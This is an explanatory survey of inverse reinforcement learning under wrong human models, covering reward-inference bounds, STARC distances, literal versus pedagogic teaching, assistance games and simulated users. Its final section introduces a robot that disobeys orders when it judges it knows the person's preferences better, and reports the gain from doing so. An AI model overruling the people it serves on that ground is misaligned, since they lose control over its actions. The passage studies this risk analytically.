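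With plenty of data, the bound follows from comparing how well the models fit. At the true θ, the learner's model fits worse than a perfect model would, by an average per observation equal to the divergence. No θ can make the learner's model fit better than a perfect model, so the best-fitting θ fits better than the true one by at most the divergence. The curve of fit against θ has curvature of at least c, so if the two values are a distance d apart, the true θ must fit worse by at least (c/2)·d². Therefore, (c/2)·d² is at most the divergence.

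In the lunch example, suppose the person really prefers crisps, by 1.19, and a weak habit adds 0.2. They choose crisps 80% of the time, so the learner infers a gap of 1.39. The divergence is about 0.0033, and c is 0.16 if the learner only considers gaps between −1.39 and 1.39. The bound then limits the error in the inferred gap to about 0.204, and the actual error is 0.2. For the earlier habit of 2, which hid a preference for salad, the divergence is about 0.42 and the bound is about 2.3. The bound therefore ensures that a weak habit causes only a small error, but a strong habit can still reverse the inferred preference. Because the bound applies to the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the largest error the bound allows.

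Log-concavity can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so it is worth 9 when θ is either 1 or 9. If the data fit two values this far apart almost equally well, a tiny error in the human model can change which one is inferred.

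Two corollaries apply the theorem to specific biases. Write A for the number of actions, R for the largest possible reward and γ for the discount factor. If the person has false beliefs about where actions lead, the divergence is at most

2·A·R·Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest total error in the person's probabilities for the outcomes of any one action. If the person is myopic and uses a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, the divergence is at most

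2·A·R·|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)·(1 − γ′))

The first bound grows in proportion to the bias, and the second does roughly the same while the bias is small, but both have very large multipliers. One of the paper's test worlds has five actions, candidate rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, which makes the first multiplier 100,000. If Δ is 0.01, the corollary guarantees only that the divergence is below 1,000. A model that gave each of the five actions an equal chance could never have a divergence above ln 5, or about 1.6, so the bound is too loose to justify optimism about tasks like this, and any support has to come from experiments.

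### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues first tested three eight-by-four grids. Each had a goal worth 3, a waypoint worth 1 and lava that trapped the person for no reward. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner knew everything about each grid except the goal's value, which it assumed was between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal even when the route was dangerous. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed they were all Boltzmann-rational, with correct beliefs and the correct discount factor.

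For both biases, a small divergence between the model and the person led to a small error in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. In one grid, underestimating the risk of slipping distorted the inferred reward faster than in the other two, but it also changed the person's behaviour faster. The effect of a bias on behaviour therefore predicted the error in the reward better than the size of the bias did.

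The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the pilot's actions. Hong and colleagues simulated some pilots who misjudged the power of the thrusters and others who had not finished learning to fly. The results followed the same pattern.

They also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. They then gave the learner a series of human models that mixed a near-optimal pilot with this imitation policy. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the imitation policy's share increased, and no small error in the human model produced a very poor estimate.

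This test has an advantage over most studies of real people: the experimenters know the true reward, because the game sets the goal. But they also used the imitation policy as the true behaviour, so the mixtures were certain to approach a perfect model. Psychologists who improve a theory of human behaviour have no such guarantee. In all these experiments, the learner also had only one unknown number to infer.

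### Judging a reward by how it ranks policies

An assistant uses an inferred reward function to choose between policies, so Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the inferred function ranks policies in the same way as the true one. They assume unlimited data, so the learner knows the person's policy exactly. Under their weaker definition, a human model is robust to an error if every reward function the learner could infer has the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger definition requires the same ranking of all policies.

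Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes:

- Multiply all rewards by the same positive number.
- Move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, while keeping the action's expected reward the same.
- Apply potential shaping: give each situation s a number Φ(s), and add γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

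To see why potential shaping doesn't affect the ranking, suppose one situation has Φ = 10 and all others have Φ = 0. Entering this situation adds 10γ to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which is 10γ when discounted to the time of entering, so the two amounts cancel.

Skalse and Abate use this result to work out which errors the three standard human models can tolerate. In the maximum-entropy model, the person maximises reward plus a weighted bonus for acting unpredictably.

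| Human model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong β only |
| Maximum-entropy | Wrong weight on the bonus, and others with no simple description | Wrong weight on the bonus only |

A wrong β in the Boltzmann model is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred reward, as it did with the lunches. The model also finds the optimal policies of someone who picks the best action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. But it can fail with the habitual crisps eater, who usually picks the worse lunch. A model that assumes the person acts optimally can't recover the whole ranking of policies even when that assumption is correct, because reward functions with the same best policy may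 rank the other policies differently.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about how the world works, except that a wrong discount factor does no harm when actions never affect what happens next. In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct ranking. Their test could only show whether two rankings were identical, so they left this question for later work.

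### A distance between rankings

The 2024 paper uses the STARC distance to measure how far apart two reward functions are. To compute it, we treat the rewards in each function as the coordinates of a vector. Among all the versions of a function that differ from it only by potential shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, we pick the shortest vector and rescale it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between the two resulting vectors.

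Suppose someone makes a single choice between soup, salad and crisps, which are worth 2, 1 and 0 to them. Potential shaping can only add the same amount to all three, so the shortest version of this reward function is (1, 0, −1), and dividing it by √2 gives it length 1. Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 give the same result, so their distance from the original is 0. Swapping the values of soup and salad gives a distance of 0.5, and reversing all the preferences gives 1.

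In general, a distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that gives every policy the same value is 0.5 away from any that doesn't. When a system optimises the wrong reward function, the distance also limits how much the person can lose, as a share of the gap between their best and worst policies.

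The Euclidean distance between two rewards can misrepresent how differently they rank the options. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) are about 20 apart but rank three dishes in the same order. A change of less than 0.05, from (0.02, 0.01, 0) to (−0.02, −0.01, 0), reverses the order.

### How a slightly wrong discount factor reverses a ranking

Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, except in worlds where actions have no influence. The same holds for any error in the learner's beliefs about where actions lead. These results cover all three standard models and should cover almost any model in which people discount at a constant rate.

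They explain the first result with a world of three states, in which a person can go straight from the start to the finish or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose Ann and Ben both get 1 for going straight there. Ann gets nothing for making the stop. Ben gets −180 for reaching the stop and 200 for going from there to the finish. Both have a discount factor of 0.90, so the 200 is worth 180 to Ben at the start, and the detour is worth nothing overall. Ann and Ben therefore behave identically, and we can't tell them apart from any number of observations in this world.

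Now suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91. With Ben's rewards, the detour is then worth −180 + 0.91 × 200 = 2, more than the 1 for going straight. With Ann's rewards, going straight is still better. The learner sees the same behaviour from both of them and draws the same conclusion, so it must be wrong about at least one. This also explains the threshold of 0.5. If two reward functions are a distance of 1 apart, any single estimate is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

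The same reversal can occur however close the two discount factors are. With 0.900 and 0.901, it occurs if Ben pays 1,800 and gets 2,000. It can also occur whether one judges the rankings by the learner's discount factor or the person's, because the learner also has pairs of reward functions that it can't tell apart, and these give different rankings at the person's discount factor.

Errors about how the world works have a similar effect. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability. Adding 100 to the reward for reaching the first and subtracting 100 from the reward for reaching the second leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. But if the learner thinks the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the change appears to raise the expected reward by 2.

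Skalse and Abate also give an example with a larger error, in which a person walks on a slippery grid. A step to the right takes the person straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, so the expected reward is also 1. Both functions reverse these signs for steps to the left, and they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, every step goes straight, so the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

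### Small changes in behaviour

Another of their theorems is about small errors in the predicted policy, whatever their cause. It applies to every human model in which slight changes to the reward cause only slight changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. For these models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead the learner to infer a reward function whose STARC distance from the true one is close to 1.

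In the lunch example, suppose someone prefers salad to crisps by only 0.1. With no habit, they choose salad about 52.5% of the time. Adding a habit worth 0.2 in favour of crisps makes them choose crisps about 52.5% of the time instead. The learner then infers that they prefer crisps by 0.1, the reverse of their true preference.

Skalse and Abate agree that this isn't too concerning by itself, since it involves a person who barely cares. They also prove that requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't avoid the problem. Potential shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily large without affecting any choice, so the part that does affect choices can still be tiny.

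This standard is so demanding that even a learner with a perfect human model isn't guaranteed to meet it. The learner still has to estimate the person's policy from a limited number of observations, so its estimate will be slightly off and the same theorem applies. The result therefore shows that a learner can't reliably rank options when the person seems nearly indifferent between them, whether or not its human model is wrong.

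### Why the two analyses disagree

Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of Hong and colleagues. They argue that distance between reward parameters is a poor measure of whether a reward function is safe to optimise, and that the assumption that only one reward function best fits the data is false in most real cases. They also call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and say it is unclear whether one should normally expect it to hold. Hong and colleagues had conceded much of this. They call their uniqueness assumption rather strong, recommend better measures of reward similarity, and hope that a weaker condition can replace log-concavity. They also warn that someone who relied on the bound when its conditions failed could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

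The choice of distance explains the disagreement about near-indifference. For the person who slightly prefers salad, the inferred gap is off by 0.2. Hong and colleagues' measure squares this, giving an error of 0.04, while STARC gives the maximum of 1. An assistant that always ordered crisps would leave this person worse off by 0.1 per lunch. If β is known, the learner can infer that this loss is small compared with the differences that usually drive the person's choices. If β is unknown, the choices might come from someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly, and then the reversal could be serious.

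Hong and colleagues themselves point out another weakness of parameter distance. Any small error in the reward leads to bad performance in some environments. They therefore don't try to bound how well a policy trained on the inferred reward would do in a new environment.

The log-concavity condition fails when the reward function isn't unique. Each action has the same probability under Ann's reward function, Ben's, and every mixture of the two. The log-probability is therefore flat between them, which makes c zero and the bound infinite. The theorem behind the optimistic verdict covers only learners that have ruled out such pairs, so it can't apply to a learner that considers every possible reward function.

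In their experiments, Hong and colleagues ruled out rewards like Ben's by fixing the layout of the rewards and letting the learner vary only one number, the value of the goal. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition in the world carries any reward, a wrong discount factor need not affect the inferred optimal policies. But a restriction only helps if the true reward function satisfies it, and a learner that scores lunches by price and taste alone can't infer a concern for health. Ben's rewards aren't unusual, since any investment has a cost now and a benefit later.

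The size of the rewards also matters. In the three-state world, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses the choice only if Ben's later payment is more than 100 times the difference in value between the two routes. If no reward can be larger than 1, the same error can reverse the choice only if the routes differ in value by less than about 0.01. STARC still counts such a reversal in full, because it ignores the overall scale of the rewards. In longer tasks, losses and gains can be many steps apart and the distortions can add up, which is why the multipliers in Hong and colleagues' corollaries grow quickly as γ approaches 1.

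Skalse and Abate study the worst case, in which one pair of reward functions is enough to make a human model fail. They suggest a more probabilistic version that would require the model to be robust only on a set of reward functions that probably contains the true one. Experiments on typical cases, including those of Chan and colleagues, have been more encouraging.

The optimistic verdict is therefore more plausible when a designer has good reason to believe the reward has a simple form and only needs to estimate a few numbers. It gives little support to fitting a flexible reward function to behaviour in a single environment, especially if someone chose the discount factor for convenience. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and using optimisation methods that allow for errors in the reward. These concerns matter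 less when a system only needs to imitate the person, since the inferred reward then doesn't have to match what the person wants.

### Using the reward in a new environment

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can watch an expert in several environments and choose which one to see next. More environments can resolve some of the ambiguity. For example, if leaving the stop took an extra step, Ben's 200 would be worth only 162 at the start, and a Boltzmann-rational Ben would avoid the detour much more reliably than Ann.

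Most of the paper's analysis assumes a correct human model, but an appendix allows the model to be slightly wrong. The appendix assumes that the expert behaves, in every available environment, exactly as the learner's model predicts for some reward function close to the true one. This could describe someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal or who acts a little more randomly than the learner thinks.

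Under this assumption, the learner's loss in each environment has a bound with two parts. One part comes from limited data and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other is proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal under the true reward, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. With enough data, the learned reward therefore works about as well in these environments as the expert does.

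If the learner's only mistake is a wrong β, the remaining loss grows at most with the square of the relative error. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong β did no harm, because it only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. Villin and colleagues also give the learner's policy a bonus for randomness, so rescaling the reward changes its weight against this bonus and makes the policy too random or not random enough.

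The assumption excludes many of the biases discussed so far, because someone with an unusual discount factor, or with false beliefs about where actions lead, will usually seem to have a different reward function in each environment. The reward function that explains the expert's behaviour must also be extremely close to the true one. In the main experiments, where each demonstration lasts 100 steps and β is 20, the guarantee requires the two reward functions to be within about 0.000005 of each other in the directions that behaviour can reveal. The true reward vector can have a length of up to 1.

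## Assuming a person is teaching when they are only acting

People often act differently when they know that somebody is learning from them. A cook washes their hands quickly after touching raw chicken when alone, but may make a point of washing them thoroughly when a beginner is watching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar example to separate doing a task from showing someone how to do it. A learner has to assume that the person is either doing or showing, and it can get this wrong even if it knows exactly how the person plans and makes mistakes.

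Ordinary IRL assumes that the person is only acting, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that IRL is the robot's best response when that assumption is true. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) proposes that the robot should instead expect the person to teach, and should consider why the person chose each action, as a listener considers why a speaker chose particular words.

Ho and colleagues found that people change their behaviour when they are teaching. In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. If the goal is up and to the right and another possible goal is below it, going up first is more revealing than going right first. Over three trials per goal, people who were teaching a partner took the more revealing route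 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for people who were only doing the task.

### Four pairings of person and robot

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it does more harm to wrongly assume that a person is teaching or to wrongly assume that they are only acting. In their example, a robot already knows that walking on the pavement is always fine. It watches a person walk somewhere and tries to learn whether walking on the grass is fine too.

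- A **literal person** only wants to get there. If the grass is fine, they are equally likely to take the grass or the pavement.
- A **literal robot** assumes that the person is literal.
- A **pedagogic person** also wants to inform a literal robot. If the grass is fine, they always walk on it.
- A **pedagogic robot** assumes that the person is pedagogic.

If the grass is off limits, both kinds of person keep to the pavement.

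Suppose each robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees the person walk on the pavement. A literal person would take the pavement half the time if the grass were fine and always if it were off limits, so the literal robot raises its probability that the grass is off limits to 2/3. The pedagogic robot becomes certain, because a pedagogic person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot may be wrong. If a literal robot watches a pedagogic person instead, it is only less confident than it could be.

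To compare all four pairings, we can take the probability that the robot gives to the truth, subtract it from 1 and square the result. Averaged over both possible rules about the grass, the errors are:

| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, which includes the assistance game. Write H0 and H1 for the literal and pedagogic person, R0 and R1 for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for the payoff they share. Then

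U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is by definition the best response to H1, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic person.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 is by definition at least as good as H0 at working with the literal robot.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is by definition the best response to H0.

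Steps 1 and 3 assume that each robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects. Step 2 assumes much less about the person, whose teaching can be clumsy or irrational as long as it leaves the literal robot no worse off than if they had just done the task.

The literal robot's two results always lie between the pedagogic robot's best and worst results, so the literal robot is the safer choice when nothing is known about the person. It isn't necessarily better on average. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot's error is 0.056 lower than the literal robot's with a pedagogic person and 0.083 higher with a literal person, so its average error is lower if more than 60% of people teach. This threshold differs from task to task and doesn't follow from the theorem.

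### A test with people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, who recruited 60 people online. The participants walked across grids of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Some earned points only for their own walk, while the others also earned the points that a second person would score on a different grid after watching them.

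The people trying to teach walked over more of the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but scored about as many points. When Ho and colleagues gave both sets of walks to a standard IRL algorithm, it learned the rewards better from the teachers' walks. This agrees with step 2 of the proof, since standard IRL is a literal robot.

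For the pedagogic robot, Milli and Dragan needed a model of how people teach. They assumed that a pedagogic person is Boltzmann-rational but plans with an altered reward:

r′ = r + κ × (rise in the literal robot's probability for the true reward function)

Here κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. The settings came from later work by Ho's group, which chose them to match how people actually taught. Each robot watched a walk and guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions.

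As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were trying to teach. But when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This goes against step 1. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate, so it must have lost that advantage because real teachers differ from the model.

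One explanation is that some of the people asked to teach were just doing the task. The literal model fit 89.7% of the first group better, but the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of those asked to teach better. Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70.0% of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

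They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and acting from one move to the next. The best single estimate for all participants was that they teach on half of their moves, and the pedagogic robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who did so. Estimates for individual participants varied widely, and many were near 0% or 100%. When each simulated person had the share of teaching moves estimated for a real participant, the robot's accuracy again fell to 90%.

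This explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot. Real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan couldn't identify, and that hurt the pedagogic robot more than the literal one. Ho and colleagues had noticed one such difference in their first experiment. People showing the way to one of the goals often swerved towards it, although the model predicted that they would act the same as people who were just doing the task.

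### Better predictions, worse inferences

A natural remedy is to give the pedagogic robot a better model of the person. Milli and Dragan tried this with a model in which people switch between teaching and acting. It predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about the reward were no more accurate.

They then prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another but infer preferences worse. Their proof uses nine abstract data points. We can think of each as a morning when a person wants tea or coffee and fetches one item while a robot watches. A teapot means tea, a filter means coffee, and milk could mean either.

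| Drink wanted | Item fetched | Mornings | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Teapot | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Tea | Milk | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coffee | Milk | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee | Filter | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability of the nine items under a model, given the drinks. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ for model 1 and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ for model 2, so the items are four times as likely under model 1. Model 1's probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly.

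The inferential likelihood is the probability that the robot gives to the nine true drinks after seeing the items. Milli and Dragan assume that the robot starts with even odds. The teapot and the filter reveal the drink for certain under both models, so only the three mornings with milk matter. Under model 1, milk is equally likely with either drink, and the robot gives each true drink a probability of 1/2. The product is 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, milk points to coffee with probability 2/3. The person wanted tea on one of these mornings and coffee on two, so the product is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model 2 predicts worse and infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3. This is a slip, since it would give 8/81, or about 0.099, and reverse the result.)

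Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

P(item | drink) × P(drink) = P(drink | item) × P(item)

The prior P(drink) is the same for both models, so a model can score well on the left side by doing well on either factor on the right. Model 1 is 4.7 times as good at predicting how often the person fetches each item overall, but this doesn't help the robot, which sees the items anyway. It is only 0.84 times as good at inferring the drink. Multiplying the two ratios gives the fourfold advantage.

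The example relies on a second error, which is that the robot starts with even odds even though the person wanted coffee on six mornings out of nine. If the robot started with odds of 2 to 1 for coffee, model 1 would score 4/27, or about 0.148, and model 2 only 16/125, or 0.128. An exactly right human model and prior together give the best inferences on average. A robot never has either, so improving its predictions doesn't guarantee better inferences.

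One could instead fit the human model directly for accurate inferences, but Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute because each step has to compare all possible reward functions. It also requires examples in which the true reward is known.

### The case for a robot that expects to be taught

Teaching can carry information that ordinary behaviour doesn't. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person and a robot who cook together. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat. Soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. On each turn, each can prepare one unit of an ingredient or wait. Only the person knows which dish they want, and they can't tell the robot.

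The robot starts with meat. A literal person who wants soup may start with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich may start with meat or bread, so the robot often can't tell which dish the person wants. In the best joint solution, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting would be a waste for somebody working alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the person wants a sandwich, because they would have prepared tomatoes if they wanted soup. In tests with various numbers of recipes, the best joint solution always produced the right dish, while a literal person and a literal robot failed up to half the time.

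Finding such solutions used to be slow because a planner had to check every rule the person might use to turn a recipe into an action. With four recipes and four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules at every step. Malik and colleagues point out that the person knows the recipe, so once the planner has fixed the robot's plan, it can compute the person's best action for each recipe directly. With three recipes and two ingredients, this change reduced the time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The method also works if the person makes mistakes, but it still assumes that they choose actions using values that account for how the robot will respond.

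Malik and colleagues then varied how the person behaved and how the robot assumed the person behaved, with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the share of trials that ended with the right dish.

| Actual person | Robot assumes pedagogic, rational | Robot assumes pedagogic, Boltzmann | Robot assumes literal, rational | Robot assumes literal, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
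| Pedagogic, Boltzmann | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, Boltzmann | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's assumption. Averaged over the four robots, the pedagogic people got the right dish more than 90% of the time, the rational literal person 70% and the Boltzmann-rational literal person 41%. The robots that assumed a rational person did about equally well whether or not they expected teaching. The table is therefore good evidence that people should teach, but weaker evidence that robots should expect them to. In a follow-up, some of the simulated people liked waiting, which a robot could mistake for a signal, and pedagogic people still did much better.

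In one cell, where the person is rational and literal, the pedagogic robot seems to do better than the literal robot, 74% to 70%. Step 3 of Milli and Dragan's proof shows that this can't happen with exact best responses, so the gap must come from chance or from an approximate solution.

Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with 12 people. The pedagogic robot was clearly more successful with five recipes but no better with two, three or four, and ten of the 12 people preferred it. But the experimenters had told everyone which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that didn't. This removed the uncertainty that worries Milli and Dragan. They suggest that making robots easier to teach may work better than making them expect teaching.

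### When a literal robot can't be corrected

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) answer Milli and Dragan with a case where a literal robot leaves the person helpless. A person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

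A literal person who wants the wide shape must place their block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can place it in either position, so they choose the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.25, this is only 0.4. The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side. Both moves complete the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide shape can't get it. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, no matter how rational the robot assumes the person is.

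A pedagogic person who wants the tall shape places the first block on top, because this leaves no doubt about the goal. Starting on the side then clearly signals the wide shape, and a pedagogic robot builds whichever shape the person wants. The person loses nothing by signalling here, since the tall shape needs a block on top anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where the person can signal every goal distinctly and without loss, a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies. Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks whether a game meets this condition and finds the signals quickly.

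The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who reasons about a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. A less reliable person's actions provide weaker evidence. With b = 0.25 and β = 1 for both players, a block at the side raises the pedagogic robot's probability for the wide shape to only about 40%, no higher than the literal robot's limit. If the person's β is 5, that probability rises to about 86%.

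Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what they do. That stronger response can also do harm. Suppose that 25% of people want the wide shape and the rest want the tall one. If people act literally, the literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 75% of the time. The pedagogic robot misreads half of those who want the tall shape, so it is right 62.5% of the time. It is always right with people who signal perfectly, so it does better overall if more than a third of people signal. A person who gets the wrong shape from the pedagogic robot can also learn to start on top next time, whereas someone who wants the wide shape cannot learn a way to get it from the literal robot.

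### Taking the human model from recordings

A designer can also avoid choosing between literal and pedagogic people by modelling what people have actually done. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant trains with a simulated person and learns to predict the plan and the person's next moves, then searches ahead for helpful actions.

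Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Two were reward-based, meaning they had learned by trial and error to build as well as possible. One of these was close to Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five real people, who built some houses alone and some with a human helper. The last three used a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding moves but stays close to the imitated behaviour.

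The reward-based models predicted real people's moves badly and built too fast. After ten minutes working alone, they had finished at least 99% of the house, while real people had finished 80%. The best imitation model predicted individual moves most accurately, but its small errors added up, and it finished only 41%. The corresponding piKL model predicted moves slightly less well and finished 75%.

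For each human model, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant and tested it with all eight simulated people. The assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with piKL generally did best. Again, the human model that predicted single moves most accurately was not the most useful, this time because it behaved unrealistically over a whole game.

Sixteen real people then worked with one of the piKL-trained assistants and needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. The assistant also learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a person removed one or two wrong ones. The assistants trained on the other seven models weren't tested with real people, so the comparison between human models is based on simulations.

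This approach assumes that new users will behave like the recorded ones. Five people who built 18 houses are a small sample, and people may teach differently once they know the assistant. The search in piKL also assumes that people are trying to build the house efficiently.

Developers of language agents face the same choice when they train with simulated users. Most use an ordinary chat model to play the user, and *MIMESIS* (2026) notes that such users tend to be too similar to one another, and more cooperative and explicit than real people. An agent trained with them gets little practice at working out what a person has left unsaid. *MIMESIS* instead trains a simulator on real conversations, with 13 patterns of behaviour taken from real users. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulated users new to both.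 The two groups of agents have not yet been compared with real people as the users.

### Learning what each other's actions mean

A person and an assistant who work together long enough could develop their own signals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only this action and responds, and then both see the reward.

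The assistant learns by trial and error without a model of the person, keeping a separate record for each action the person might take. It needs to know only its own options and the rewards it receives. The person has the harder job, because they must repeatedly compute a good plan for both players from the preferences so far and play their own half of it. They must also change the plan rarely enough for the assistant to learn the other half.

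If both follow these algorithms, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The bound on the average shortfall from this 63% shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the person can use a series of actions to communicate each new plan, and halving the bound takes only four times as many rounds.

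The guarantee therefore still needs an assumption about the person, but the assumption is now about how the person plays the game rather than part of the assistant's model. Real people don't compute joint plans in this way, and the proof doesn't cover someone who simply acts on their preferences. The proof lets preferences change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. It also requires the assistant to see the true reward after every round, and most systems that learn from behaviour do so because nobody can supply that reward.

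## A robot that overrules orders while missing something the person cares about

A direct order to a robot, like a choice, is evidence of what the person wants, but people sometimes order things that don't serve them well. A robot that has learned the person's preferences could then serve them better by ignoring the order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study when this works and what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong.

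### The supervision game

In each round of the game, a person orders an action, and a robot either carries it out or does something else. As in the assistance game, they share a reward whose parameter θ only the person knows. The reward for action a is θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the action's features, such as the taste and price of a lunch, and θ lists how much the person cares about each feature. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so most orders are good but some are mistakes. Nothing the robot does in one round affects the next.

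Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the average reward it earns beyond what following the order would have earned.

Suppose a person values tea 1 unit more than coffee and has β = 1. They order tea on 73% of mornings and mistakenly order coffee on the other 27%. A robot that has learned this preference serves tea every morning. Its obedience is 73% and its autonomy advantage is 0.27 per morning. The whole gain comes from the mornings when it disobeys, because on the other mornings an obedient robot would also serve tea.

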